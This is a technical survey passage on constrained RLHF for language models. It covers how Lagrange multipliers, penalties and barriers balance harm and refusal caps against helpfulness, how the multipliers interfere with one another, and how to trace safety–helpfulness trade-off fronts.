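C-DPO, a 2024 method by Liu, Sun and Zheng, combines DPO with dual descent. As Huang and colleagues describe it, each round trains a model on artificial preferences for the current composite reward, measures the constraint, and updates the multiplier. Li and colleagues instead group it with methods that take only a few training steps between updates. Huang and colleagues also point out that its update lets the multiplier go below zero, which matters when a constraint is slack. If the harm cap in the three-answer example were 0.80, the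 unconstrained policy would already meet it, with average harm of 0.665. An update that allows negative multipliers would keep lowering λ to −0.70, where average harm reaches the cap, so training would reward the dangerous answer.

SACPO, from Wachi and colleagues, handles one objective at a time. They prove that in the ideal case this gives the same policy as training on reward and safety together, which follows from the closed form. Aligning to the reward alone multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β). Aligning to safety, with the result as the new reference, then multiplies it by exp(−λc/β). The product of the two factors is exp((r − λc)/β), the same factor as in the constrained solution. In the three-answer example, the first step gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the second multiplies the weight of A by exp(−2.88), or 0.056. After rescaling, the probabilities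 are 0.100, 0.658 and 0.242, as before.

With N costs, the same argument allows N + 1 steps, and the order doesn't matter in theory. In practice, each step inherits the errors of the one before, and training the last quality may partly undo the others. The method also doesn't determine λ. Huang and colleagues note that Wachi and colleagues set it conservatively, so the resulting policy may not solve the original problem. Finding a better value means repeating the safety step, which takes little compute with one cost but a lot with ten.

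Primal-dual DPO, from Du and colleagues, adjusts the multiplier during training. It computes the reward from its helpfulness model's probabilities, much as PECAN does, and trains the constrained model with a rearranged DPO objective. Du and colleagues prove bounds on the lost reward and the violation of the limit. The bounds don't yet cover neural-network policies, for which the problem can be non-convex, and the proofs assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

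According to Huang and colleagues, the experiments on C-DPO and SACPO used one constraint, and the problem Du and colleagues state has a single cost. Cat-DPO is the exception among the preference methods described so far because it has a separate safety margin for each harm category.

### Methods without learned multipliers

A developer can also replace the multiplier update, most simply with a fixed weight on the cost. Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF with fixed weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. With GPT-4 as the judge, the two lowest weights and the three highest improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF. Part of this gap may come from scaling, because the fixed-weight reward, r − νc, lacks Safe RLHF's division by 1 + λ. At a weight of 100, the cost term is large enough to overwhelm an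 ordinary KL penalty.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* uses a fixed rectified penalty, which charges only for the part of a cost above its limit. If the limit applies to the average, the objective is:

E[r₀] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) − Σᵢ Λᵢ·max(0, E[cᵢ] − dᵢ)

The constants Λᵢ never change. By the theory of exact penalties, this objective has the same solution as the constrained problem whenever each Λᵢ is at least as large as the ideal multiplier, which is 2.88 in the three-answer example. A rectified penalty with a weight of 5 brings average harm to exactly 0.10, because reducing harm further would lower reward without lowering the penalty. An ordinary fixed weight of 5 would reduce harm to 0.013 but also lower reward. A rectified penalty with a weight of 2 is too small and leaves harm at 0.21.

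So the developer needs only a large enough constant instead of the exact multiplier, which simplifies training with several costs. But the constant can still be too small. When the harm and refusal caps in the earlier example were nearly infeasible, the ideal multipliers were 6.08 and 4.08, so a constant of 5 for both would exceed the harm cap. A very large constant makes training unstable because the penalty switches on and off at the threshold. If true average harm is 0.10, a batch of 64 answers gives an estimate with a standard error of 0.04, and the penalty jumps between zero and its full strength from batch to batch.

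*L3Ms* uses logarithmic barriers, which penalize the policy before it reaches the cap. In its basic form, a barrier adds μ·log(dᵢ − E[cᵢ]) to the objective for each constraint, and this term falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches its cap. Near the solution, the term acts like a multiplier of μ/(dᵢ − E[cᵢ]). The three-answer model ends with average harm of 0.070 when μ = 0.1 and 0.097 when μ = 0.01, so the policy stays inside the cap and approaches it as μ shrinks. The logarithm is undefined for a policy that violates the cap, as most do at the start of training, so a practical version has to extend the barrier beyond the cap.

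Meta's Constrained Generative Policy Optimization uses many judges, each a program or a language model that decides whether an answer breaks a particular rule. The basic idea suits a long list of rules, because each new rule needs a new judge but no new multiplier. Suppose every answer that fails any judge gets a reward of 0. If one judge rejects A for harm and another rejects C for refusing, the three-answer policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.107, 0.787 and 0.107. B's probability rises a great deal without any tuning. But the developer can't set targets of 0.05 for harm and 0.20 for refusals, because both rates follow from β and the reward given to rejected answers. A minor breach also counts as much as a serious one.

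Few studies compare fixed penalties with learned multipliers under several constraints. *CAPO* (2026) does, but it optimizes the system prompts of language-model agents, not the model's weights. In each round, a language model rewrites some of the prompts, and the program measures how far each constraint is from its threshold and adjusts that constraint's multiplier accordingly. Prompt searches with fixed weights failed to meet the constraints across all the test domains, as did a reinforcement-learning baseline with fixed penalties, while the versions with multipliers moved prompts into the feasible region. Because a prompt is much easier to change than a network, the result is weak evidence about how stable the multipliers would be in RLHF. It does suggest that a fixed penalty tuned for one domain seldom works in another.

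### Why the last model can miss its thresholds

The usual guarantee covers only the average policy over training, but developers deploy the final one. Li and colleagues use a small example to show how much the final policy can differ from the average.

Let x be how far the average cost is above its cap, and y how far the multiplier is below its ideal value. A multiplier that is too low lets the cost rise, and a cost that is too high raises the multiplier. With step size α and a number σ for how strongly the two are linked, the updates are:

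x ← x + ασy
y ← y − ασx

The solution is x = y = 0. The squares of the two new values add up to (1 + α²σ²)(x² + y²), so every step moves the pair further from the solution. In Li and colleagues' terms, the update matrix has eigenvalues 1 ± iασ. Their imaginary part makes the pair rotate around the solution, and their magnitude, √(1 + α²σ²), is above 1, so the pair spirals outwards. With ασ = 0.1, the distance from the solution grows by 0.5% per step and is 145 times its starting value after 1,000 steps.

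The average is much closer to the solution because the pair spends as much time on one side of it as on the other. With σ = 1 and T steps of size 1/√T, the pair ends about 1.65 times as far from the solution as it started, however large T is. The distance from the average of all the pairs to the solution is at most 2.65/√T times the starting distance, which is less than 0.03 times for 10,000 steps. To benefit from that average, a developer would have to keep all the saved policies and pick one at random for each request. Developers are unlikely to want to run a chatbot that way, and half of those policies would be over the cap.

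Real constrained RLHF is less extreme because the KL penalty damps the policy updates. The multipliers have no such damping because the Lagrangian is linear in them, so Li and colleagues argue that the standard guarantee still covers only the average of the iterates. Their example has one prompt and two answers, with rewards of 1 and 0. The constraint allows the first answer at most 30% of the time, and the reference policy already gives it exactly 30% of the time. The solution is to leave the policy unchanged, with a multiplier of 1. With β = 0.05 and a step size of 0.6 for both the policy and the multiplier, standard updates oscillated without settling.

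The step sizes explain much of this. Near the solution, if both updates use the old values, each step multiplies the distance to the solution by about 1.02, so the updates spiral outwards. They spiral inwards if the multiplier's step size times the variance of the cost is less than β. The variance here is 0.21, so any multiplier step size below 0.24 is small enough. If the multiplier instead responds to the new policy, the factor is about 0.985 even with steps of 0.6. A developer whose multipliers oscillate should therefore lower their step size and measure the costs on answers from the updated policy before trying a more complex algorithm.

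### Optimistic updates

Li and colleagues' remedy, the optimistic primal-dual algorithm, keeps an actual policy and actual multipliers, and uses a prediction of each to make the next move:

1. Predict the next policy, starting from the actual one and using the last predicted multipliers.
2. Predict the next multipliers, starting from the actual ones and using the costs of the last predicted policy.
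3. Update the actual policy with the predicted multipliers.
4. Update the actual multipliers with the costs of the predicted policy.

The practical version changes one line of the multiplier update, replacing the latest violation g_t with 2g_t − g_{t−1}, which assumes that the last change will continue. Suppose the average cost was 0.30 above its cap and is now 0.20 above. The update uses 0.10, so the multiplier rises more slowly than it would with 0.20. If the violation then drops to 0.05, the update uses −0.10 and the multiplier starts to fall before the cost reaches the cap. In the rotating example with ασ = 0.1, this kind of update shrinks the distance to the solution by 0.5% per step, while the standard update increases it by 0.5%.

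For ideal policies, Li and colleagues prove that the last policy and the last multipliers both approach the solution, and that the distance shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. The proof needs three assumptions:

- Some policy clears every threshold by a margin.
- All scores lie within a fixed range.
- The reference policy gives every possible answer at least some minimum probability.

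It covers any number of constraints, but its example step size, 1/(3√N·R_max), shrinks as constraints are added. Here N is the number of constraints and R_max is the largest possible score. If R_max is 10, the step size is 1/30 for one constraint and about 1/112 for 14.

The result is weaker for a real network, where the last policy ends up in a region around the best one the network can reach. The size of that region depends on the errors in each update and on the minimum probability of an answer. Because any one long answer from a language model has a tiny probability, the region could be so large that the theorem is little help in predicting the outcome of a particular training run. Li and colleagues also assume that small changes in the parameters cause only limited changes in the log-probabilities.

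The larger experiment trained Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues released. It used ordinary PPO to update the policy and applied the optimistic correction only to the multiplier's update. The optimistic version met the safety constraint with competitive reward, while the standard version was less safe by the end of training. In tests with the same reward and cost models, the optimistic version also scored higher on both reward and safety.

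Li and colleagues deliberately chose large step sizes to make the standard method unstable. The policy's learning rate was five times the one Dai and colleagues used, and the multiplier's step size of 0.5 was 50 times their first-round value. The experiment is good evidence that optimism tolerates bad settings, but it can't show that optimism beats a well-tuned standard method. It also had only one constraint, so it doesn't test whether several multipliers settle together. Optimism adds almost no overhead, so it is still reasonable to try when a multiplier keeps swinging.

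### The choices compared

In the table, N is the number of costs. Optimistic updates can be added to the alternating method without extra runs or models.

| Method | Training runs for one set of thresholds | Models needed | Use with several constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating updates | One | Policy, reference, reward model, N cost models and up to N + 1 value functions | Two and three components on GPT-2; one merged cost in Safe RLHF |
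| Near-complete training before each multiplier update | One per multiplier update, often 5 or more | As above | Formulation allows several costs |
| Multipliers computed first | One, or N + 2 without score models | Score models only for stored answers and artificial preferences; policy and reference in training | Theory covers several; experiments had one |
| Preference pairs | One per multiplier update for C-DPO, N + 1 steps for SACPO, two for primal-dual DPO | Usually the policy and one or two frozen models | One constraint, except for the category margins in Cat-DPO |
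| Fixed penalties, barriers or judges | One, if the constants suit the task | Policy, reference and one scorer or judge per rule | Many judges at Meta; fixed penalties missed constraints in the tests on agents' prompts |

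## When multipliers interfere with one another

Each constraint has its own multiplier, but all the multipliers act on the same policy. Raising the harm multiplier moves probability from harmful answers to other answers, some of which may be refusals, so the refusal rate can rise even though its own multiplier hasn't changed. The formula for the ideal policy gives the size of this effect.

### How one multiplier changes another cost

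Take the logarithm of π_λ(y|x) and differentiate it with respect to λⱼ. The reference probability and the reward don't depend on λⱼ, so only the cost and the normalizing constant Z(x) contribute:

∂log π_λ(y|x) / ∂λⱼ = −(cⱼ(x, y) − E[cⱼ | x]) / β

Here E[cⱼ | x] is the policy's average cost on prompt x. An answer loses probability if its cost is above that average and gains probability if its cost is below it. To get the effect on another cost, multiply this expression by cᵢ and average over the policy's answers. The result is a covariance, and averaging it over prompts gives

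∂E[cᵢ] / ∂λⱼ = −(1/β) · E_x[Cov(cᵢ, cⱼ)]

Raising λⱼ therefore lowers every cost that is positively correlated with cⱼ and raises every cost that is negatively correlated with it. When i and j are the same, the covariance is a variance and can't be negative, so raising a multiplier never increases its own cost. The effect is also symmetric, so a small increase in the harm multiplier changes refusals by as much as the same increase in the refusal multiplier changes harm. Latham and Moharrami derive the same matrix of covariances for floors on rewards, but with the opposite sign, because raising the multiplier on a floor pushes its reward up.

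The covariance is measured across answers to the same prompt, and pooling all the answers in a batch can give the wrong sign. Suppose half of the prompts are hostile. Half of the answers to each hostile prompt score 3 for harm and 1 for needless caution, and the other half score 1 and 3. Both scores are always 0 on ordinary prompts. The covariance is −1 within each hostile prompt and 0 within each ordinary one, so the average is −0.5. The pooled covariance is +0.5, because both scores are higher on hostile prompts. A developer who relied on the pooled covariance would expect the harm multiplier to reduce needless caution, but the multiplier would increase it.

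Estimating the right covariance takes at least two answers per prompt. With two answers, the estimate is half the product of the difference in one cost and the difference in the other, averaged over prompts. Stored answers from the reference policy are enough for a first estimate, but the covariance changes as the policy changes, so the developer should repeat the estimate during training.

The formula also gives a reason to divide constraints by prompt group. If one constraint covers only privacy prompts and another only violence prompts, each multiplier changes the ideal policy only on its own prompts, so the two don't interfere.

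A real network shares its parameters across all prompts, so it can show more interference than the formula predicts. For example, if every answer to a prompt about "killing" a Linux process has a harm cost of zero, a harm multiplier wouldn't make the ideal policy more cautious on that prompt. A real network might still become more cautious because it has learned to refuse violent requests.

### Capping harm and refusals together

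In the three-answer example, harm and refusal never occur in the same answer, so their covariance is −P(A)·P(C), which is −0.060 before training on the harm cap. The unconstrained policy refuses with probability 0.090, so it meets a refusal cap of 0.10. Raising only the harm multiplier, to 2.88, lowers harm to 0.10 but increases refusals to 0.242, which is above their cap.

If both caps bind, A and C each have a probability of 0.10 and B has 0.80. The weights of A and C must then each be one eighth of B's weight:

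exp(3 − λ_harm) = exp(2)/8, so λ_harm = 1 + ln 8 = 3.08

exp(1 − λ_refusal) = exp(2)/8, so λ_refusal = −1 + ln 8 = 1.08

The harm multiplier λ_harm has to rise from 2.88 to 3.08 because the refusal multiplier moves probability away from C, and part of it goes to A. If λ_harm stayed at 2.88, harm would be 0.119. At the solution, the covariance of the two costs is −0.01 and each variance is 0.09, so raising either multiplier lowers the cost it constrains nine times as fast as it raises the other cost.

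Adding the refusal cap raises the average reward from 1.86 to 2.00, since refusals have the lowest reward. But the KL divergence rises from 0.25 to 0.46, and the full objective falls from 1.61 to 1.54, which a developer who watches only the reward would miss.

The next table shows both multipliers under the usual update rule. Both start at zero with a step size of 10, and the ideal policy is recomputed at each update.

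| Update | λ_harm | λ_refusal | Average harm | Average refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.665 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 5.65 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.267 |
| 2 | 4.72 | 1.67 | 0.022 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 3.94 | 1.30 | 0.046 | 0.087 |
| 4 | 3.40 | 1.17 | 0.075 | 0.095 |
| 5 | 3.15 | 1.12 | 0.094 | 0.097 |
| 6 | 3.09 | 1.09 | 0.099 | 0.099 |

The first update overshoots on harm, which nearly triples the refusal rate. The refusal multiplier is still zero because the refusal rate was within its cap when the update began. It then overshoots too, before both multipliers settle. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that violations continue if a multiplier adjusts too slowly, and that the policy becomes too cautious if it adjusts too aggressively. With two constraints, both can happen at once, as they do after the first update, when the policy is far too cautious about harm and far over its refusal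 cap.

### Costs that measure the same thing

Suppose two cost models both score A as 1 and the other answers as 0, both have a cap of 0.10, and refusals have no cap. The composite reward contains −(λ₁ + λ₂)c, where c is the shared score, so only the sum of the multipliers affects the policy. Any pair that adds up to 2.88 is a solution. The update rule changes both multipliers by the same amount at every step, so their starting values determine the split. If both start at 0, they end at 1.44 each, and if they start at 1 and 0, they end at 1.94 and 0.94. The individual values therefore don't measure how important each constraint is.

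Duplicate costs also make the updates less stable. With two copies of a cost, the sum of their multipliers moves twice as far at each update as either multiplier does. With one harm cost, the best step size near the solution is about 11. With two copies and the same step size, each update overshoots the solution by as much as the sum was off before, so the sum never settles. With three copies, the swings grow.

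If two caps on the same cost differ, the ambiguity disappears. With caps of 0.10 and 0.15, the looser one is slack and its multiplier falls to zero.

Latham and Moharrami's general condition for unique multipliers is that no weighted combination of the constrained scores, except the one with all weights zero, is constant across answers for almost every prompt. For linear reward models, this means there can't be more constraints than features.

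Costs that are nearly the same satisfy the condition, but their multipliers are sensitive to small changes. Suppose two costs each have a variance of 0.09 and their covariance is 0.085, with both caps binding and β = 1. Tightening one cap by 0.01 then raises its multiplier by about 1.03 and lowers the other by about 0.97. With a single constraint, the same tightening raises the multiplier by only 0.11. Small errors in the estimated costs have a similar effect, so the two multipliers can move far in opposite directions while the policy hardly changes.

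A combination of scores is also constant when two scores are exact opposites. *L3Ms* tested this case by giving a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model a minimum and a maximum average answer length. The two scores are the length and its negative, so their equally weighted sum is always zero and has no effect on training. When the limits were separate constraints, the average length ended within the range in ten tests with different ranges, some only 12.5 tokens wide. The fine-tuning loss stayed between 0.804 and 0.811, compared with 0.805 for a model without constraints. At most one of the two limits can bind if the range has any width, so the multipliers don't interfere with each other. But the experiment used logarithmic barriers, and length is easy to measure exactly, unlike harm.

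### Thresholds that no policy can meet

In the earlier example where 30% of prompts have no careful answer, the sum of the two multipliers grew without limit. The same happens with any infeasible set of caps, because there are non-negative weights wᵢ, not all zero, and a positive number ε such that every policy satisfies

Σᵢ wᵢ(E[cᵢ] − dᵢ) ≥ ε

With step size η, each update therefore raises the weighted sum Σᵢ wᵢλᵢ by at least ηε. In the example, both weights are 1 and ε is 0.10. The costs stay flat while the multipliers grow linearly. In a feasible problem, the increases shrink as the costs approach their caps.

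The logarithmic update that Dai and colleagues used fails much faster, because its step grows with the multiplier. With their later step size of 0.04 and a steady violation of one point, a multiplier that starts at 1 reaches 4.4 after 20 updates and passes 100 after 27. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that handle both images and text, uses the same kind of update.

Bounded multipliers make an infeasible set of floors harder to notice. Under the mixing rule of Moskovitz and colleagues, no component's weight can exceed 1, so when the floors can't all be met together, several weights stay near 1 while their components remain below their floors.

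### How normalization spreads a change

Dividing the training signal by 1 + Σλᵢ links every weight to every multiplier. The weights in the running example are:

| Constraints | Reward | Harm | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm only | 0.26 | 0.74 | none |
| Harm and refusal | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.21 |

Adding the refusal constraint cuts the weight on harm from 0.74 to 0.60, even though the harm multiplier itself rises, and cuts the weight on reward by a quarter. With 14 constraints whose multipliers are all 1, the weight on reward would be 0.07. In the infeasible case, it shrinks towards zero.

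The division leaves the balance between reward and costs unchanged, so it doesn't change the ideal policy if it also applies to the whole KL penalty. The model may learn helpfulness more slowly, however. If the KL penalty is outside the division, as in Safe RLHF, it grows with the multipliers and can make a cap impossible to meet. In the running example, the method can meet the harm cap alone only if β is below 0.66, and both caps only if β is below 0.24. A value of β that worked for one constraint can therefore fail after the developer adds another, even though the thresholds are feasible, and the log will look the same as when they are infeasible.

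Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, found another link of this kind. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common alternative to PPO that needs no value function. It draws a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the developer combines the reward and costs before this step, the standard deviation depends on all the multipliers, so changing one multiplier rescales the reward and every cost.

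Suppose a group of four answers has two of type A and one each of types B and C, and the refusal multiplier is 1. At a harm multiplier of 3, the combined scores are 0, 0, 2 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.87. At a harm multiplier of 5, they are −2, −2, 2 and 0, with a standard deviation of 1.66. Raising the harm multiplier therefore cuts the pressure against refusals by about half, although the refusal multiplier is still 1.

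Girgis and colleagues propose standardizing the reward and each cost separately within the group before combining them with the multipliers, which removes the shared standard deviation. Some competition remains because they also convert the multipliers into shares that add up to one, so increasing one share reduces the others.

Standardizing each reward and cost separately changes the problem slightly. A refusal has a standardized cost of 2.65 if it is the only one in a group of eight answers, but 1 if the group has four refusals. The same multiplier therefore penalizes a rare refusal more than a common one, and the multipliers no longer correspond exactly to those of the original problem. The thresholds still work as the developer intended, because the multiplier updates use the unstandardized violation rates.

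### A bound on the multipliers

Latham and Moharrami's bound on the size of the multipliers, mentioned earlier, helps to tell large but legitimate values from runaway ones. In symbols it is:

Σₖ ρₖλₖ ≤ g(0) − J(π̃)

Here π̃ is the policy with slack ρₖ on each constraint k, J(π̃) is its average reward minus the KL penalty, and g(0) is the unconstrained optimum.

In the running example, let π̃ always give the careful answer B. It has no harm and no refusals, so its slack is 0.1 on each cap. Its reward is 2 and its KL divergence from the reference policy is ln 3 = 1.10, so J(π̃) = 0.90, while g(0) = 2.31. The bound is then

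0.1·λ_harm + 0.1·λ_refusal ≤ 1.41

so the two multipliers add up to at most 14.1. The actual sum is 4.16, so the bound is loose by a factor of more than three. It is still useful as a limit on the updates, since no solution lies beyond it. If the sum reaches 14.1 and keeps pushing against the limit, something other than a strict threshold is wrong.

For a language model, a good choice of π̃ is a hypothetical policy that draws answers from the reference policy until one passes a check on every cost. If a tenth of the reference answers to each prompt pass, this policy's KL divergence is ln 10 ≈ 2.3, whatever the length of the answers. The developer can estimate its reward and slacks from stored answers, and g(0) from the same data with the dual function. A π̃ that always gives one particular long answer is a poor choice because the reference policy gives that answer a tiny probability, which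 makes the KL term huge.

The estimate is reliable only if the learned scores are accurate. The bound also assumes the network reaches the ideal policy π̃. A network that can't get close to π̃ may need larger multipliers or fail to meet the thresholds at all.

### What experiments have measured

A direct test of interference would use at least two learned costs, change one multiplier while holding the others fixed, and compare the change in each cost with the covariance formula's prediction. The experiments described so far don't do this. Latham and Moharrami, and Li and colleagues, prove results for any number of constraints but run their language-model experiments with only one.

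*L3Ms* comes closest to showing this interference with learned scores. It trains two reward models, for helpfulness and harmlessness, whose scores are negatively correlated, and sets a floor for each. With the helpfulness floor at 4, raising the harmlessness floor from 0 to 1 and then 2 raised the fine-tuning loss from 0.804 to 0.809 and 0.818, as one would expect if the two floors compete. But these increases are small relative to the loss's standard deviation of 0.3 across test examples, and they don't show how much one multiplier affected the other score.

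The team also compared its barriers with learned multipliers on three pairs of floors. The learned multipliers pushed both scores further above the floors than necessary and had higher losses, 0.822 to 0.825 compared with 0.814 to 0.820 for the barriers. The team reports that learned multipliers were extremely sensitive to the learning rate. Interference or a multiplier that falls too slowly after its floor is met could cause the overshoot, and the final scores aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

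In their GPT-2 experiments, Moskovitz and colleagues varied the thresholds, not the multipliers, and they call for tests with more than two components.

Girgis and colleagues isolate one cause of interference by comparing the two ways of combining scores. In a small grid world, an agent had to reach a goal while stepping on lava at most 1% of the time and running its battery low at most 1% of the time. Learning was more stable over 512,000 episodes with separate standardization. They also report that it improved adherence to constraints in a driving benchmark and a mathematical reasoning task, with equal or better task performance. All of their costs are yes-or-no checks, so they avoid the errors and drifting scales of learned cost models. The evidence that normalization matters is fairly good, but no one has measured how strongly harm, refusal and privacy costs interfere in a large chat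 model.

### Reading the logs and choosing a remedy

In an uneventful run, the multiplier rises at first and then falls, as in the log that Du and colleagues published for a single constraint. With several constraints, a developer should log every multiplier, every average cost, the KL divergence and the within-prompt covariances, because the multipliers alone are hard to interpret.

| Sign in the log | Likely cause | Remedy |
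|---|---|---|
| A multiplier leaves zero only after another has risen, then both level off | Costs that move in opposite directions | None needed |
| Two multipliers keep a constant gap, or make large opposite moves while the policy barely changes | Redundant costs | Merge them or drop one |
| Several multipliers climb in straight lines while their costs stay flat above the caps | Infeasible thresholds, or a KL penalty outside the division that is too strong | Loosen a cap or redefine a cost; lower β |
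| Two costs swing in turn, one above its cap while the other is below | Step sizes too large for costs that move in opposite directions | Slow one update |
| Caps hold but reward stalls each time a constraint is added | Normalization shrinks the reward's weight | Drop slack constraints, or train longer |
| Changing one multiplier weakens the response to another in GRPO | Shared standard deviation | Standardize each signal separately |

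A developer can check whether two constraints are redundant by holding one multiplier at zero for a short run. If the other multiplier rises to the previous sum of the two and both costs stay under their caps, the developer can drop the constraint with the looser cap. The developer should keep measuring the dropped cost, since the two costs may diverge as the policy changes. Merging constraints works only if their costs measure the same thing. Merging harm with refusal would bring back the problem that separate constraints were meant to solve.

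If the thresholds can't all be met at once, the ones whose multipliers keep climbing are the candidates for loosening. Removing one of these thresholds for a short run shows whether the other multipliers then level off.

Slowing one multiplier's updates reduces the swings, but its constraint takes longer to satisfy. In the running example, lowering the step size for harm from 10 to 3 cuts the peak refusal rate from 0.267 to 0.197. But after four updates harm is still at 0.138, while with the larger step size it is already under the cap. If the model isn't in use during training, the extra harm matters little, and it is usually better to slow the multiplier that causes the largest side effects.

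It can also help to update the multipliers in turn, adjusting each until its own cap holds exactly, and then repeat the cycle. Starting with harm, the first round in the example gives λ_harm = 2.88 and λ_refusal = 1.06, and the second gives λ_harm = 3.08 and λ_refusal = 1.08, so two rounds are enough. For ideal policies, each round multiplies the error by about the square of the correlation between the costs, which is 0.012 here. For the near-duplicates above, the square is 0.89, and this method would take dozens of rounds. When training stops, the cap for the last multiplier updated holds exactly, so the most important constraint should come last.

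## Tracing the safety–helpfulness trade-off by varying thresholds

Once the multipliers settle, the developer has one model for one set of thresholds, which isn't enough to tell whether those thresholds were a good choice. Lowering the harm cap from 0.10 to 0.05, for example, might reduce helpfulness hardly at all or a great deal. To find out, the developer needs several models with different trade-offs and a plot of their helpfulness against harm.

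One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every axis and better on at least one. The models that no other model dominates form the trade-off front, or Pareto front. A developer choosing among these models can't gain helpfulness without accepting a higher value of at least one cost.

The developer can sweep thresholds by picking several caps and letting training find the multipliers for each, or sweep weights by picking several fixed weights and measuring the resulting costs. The table shows a threshold sweep for the three-answer example, with the refusal cap fixed at 0.10. The objective is the average reward minus the KL penalty.

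| Harm cap | λ_harm | λ_refusal | Average reward | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.78 | 1.17 | 1.92 | 1.24 |
| 0.05 | 3.83 | 1.14 | 1.95 | 1.37 |
| 0.10 | 3.08 | 1.08 | 2.00 | 1.54 |
| 0.20 | 2.25 | 0.95 | 2.10 | 1.80 |
| 0.40 | 1.22 | 0.61 | 2.30 | 2.14 |

A weight sweep would give the same five policies if the developer happened to pick these multipliers as weights. Evenly spaced weights work less well. With no refusal cap, harm weights of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 give average harm of 0.665, 0.42, 0.21, 0.09, 0.035 and 0.013, so half of the runs are below 0.10 and none is between 0.21 and 0.42. If refusals also have to stay at 0.10, the developer must retune the refusal weight every time the harm weight changes.

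### Multipliers as prices

Each threshold dᵢ enters the dual function D(λ) only through the term λᵢdᵢ, so loosening cap i by δ raises D by exactly λᵢδ at the old multipliers. The best achievable objective is the minimum of D, which may now lie at slightly different multipliers, where D is a little lower. The objective therefore rises by at most λᵢδ, and by almost exactly that if δ is small. The multiplier λᵢ is the local rate at which the best achievable objective rises as cap i is loosened, which Chittepu and colleagues call a shadow price.

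In the running example with both caps at 0.10, loosening the harm cap to 0.11 raises the objective by 0.030, close to 0.01 times the cap's multiplier of 3.08. Loosening the refusal cap by the same amount raises it by only 0.010. Of the gain from the harm cap, 0.010 comes from higher average reward and 0.020 from a smaller KL penalty. A multiplier therefore measures how fast the full objective rises as a cap is loosened, which can differ a lot from how fast helpfulness rises.

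The change in the objective per unit of threshold depends on how far the threshold moves. Loosening the harm cap to 0.20 raises the objective by 0.263, compared with the 0.308 predicted by the initial multiplier, and tightening it to 0.05 lowers the objective by 0.171, compared with a predicted 0.154. Because λᵢδ is an upper bound on the change in the objective for a threshold change δ of any size, one finished run gives an upper bound on the objective at every other threshold.

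### Where the two sweeps part

Both sweeps can reach the same points in the three-answer example because any mixture of two ideal policies is also a policy. A real network can reach only some policies, so a weight sweep can miss useful models. Suppose training can produce only the three models below. The last three columns show each model's reward minus w times its cost.

| Model | Cost | Reward | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 1.5 |
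|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 5 | 4 | 1.5 | −1 | −3.5 |
| Permissive | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 | −5 |

None of the three models dominates another. The middle model scores higher than the cautious one only if w is below 0.8, and higher than the permissive one only if w is above 1.2, so no fixed weight selects it. A cap of 5 selects it, because the cap excludes the permissive model and the middle model has a higher reward than the cautious one.

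Learning the multiplier doesn't produce the middle model either, since each round of training still maximises a weighted sum. With a cap of 5, a step size of 0.1 and a starting multiplier of 0.2, training first selects the permissive model. Its cost is 5 over the cap, so the multiplier rises to 0.7 and then to 1.2. Training then selects the cautious model, the multiplier falls back to 0.7, and training selects the permissive model again. The two outer models keep alternating, so the final model depends on when training stops.

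A developer who sends each request to one of the two outer models at random gets an average reward of 5 at an average cost of 5, while the middle model has a reward of 4 at the same cost. But half of the requests go to a model with twice the permitted cost, so a developer who wants one predictable model may still prefer the middle one.

Selecting the second model requires a penalty that isn't proportional to the cost. A rectified penalty of 2 points for each point of cost above the cap gives the three models scores of 0, 4 and 0. Hounie and colleagues add a squared penalty to their multipliers for the same reason, and report that this worked better than multipliers alone in their tasks. Wachi and colleagues warn against replacing a constrained problem with a fixed weight, a mistake known as the scalarization fallacy. For a neural network, learning the weight instead of fixing it doesn't remove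 the problem.

### Fronts from trained models

The 2023 comparison between Safe RLHF and seven fixed weights is the best-known evidence for learned multipliers. Dai and colleagues plotted how often GPT-4 preferred each model's answers to those of Alpaca-7B, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and drew a curve through the fixed-weight models. Safe RLHF lay beyond the curve. However, they varied the weight and not the threshold, so the plot has only one point for Safe RLHF and doesn't show the trade-off curve it would trace at different thresholds. Wachi and colleagues point out that the study also used red-team prompts to judge helpfulness. On such prompts, a judge tends to rate a safe model as more helpful than people would.

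Wachi and colleagues traced a front for SACPO by varying β/λ, the KL weight divided by the multiplier, in the safety step. GPT-4 again judged helpfulness on 129 benign prompts and safety on 83 red-team prompts. Changing the ratio moved the models along a fairly smooth curve, and several beat the released Safe RLHF models on both measures. This is a strong result because two of the three Safe RLHF models had more and better training data. But the order and choice of algorithms mattered more than the theory predicts. Replacing DPO with KTO, which learns from single labelled answers, made the safety step much worse. Doing safety first and helpfulness second left a noticeable gap at a ratio of 0.01.

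The prompt sets are also small. If a model wins 80% of 83 comparisons, the standard error is 4.4 percentage points, so neighbouring points on the curve could change order by chance.

Two studies varied the threshold directly. Huang and colleagues did so with the eight safety margins described earlier. Du and colleagues varied the cap for the learned-multiplier version of their primal-dual DPO, with these results on the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts:

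| Cap in training | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −2.47 | −12.34 |
| 1.495 | 3.05 | −9.96 |
| 1.5 | 4.54 | −4.26 |
| 1.6 | 5.63 | 1.66 |

As expected, a looser cap gives more reward and more cost, but the measured cost exceeds the cap in three of the four rows. Training used one cost model to adjust the multiplier and evaluation used another, so it is unclear whether the constraint failed or the two models' scales differ.

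It is also odd that moving the cap by 0.005, from 1.495 to 1.5, raises the reward by 5.7 points, more than twice the effect of moving it from 1.4 to 1.495. Each run had only 20 training steps and started from a model trained with a fixed weight of 2, so chance may explain much of this.

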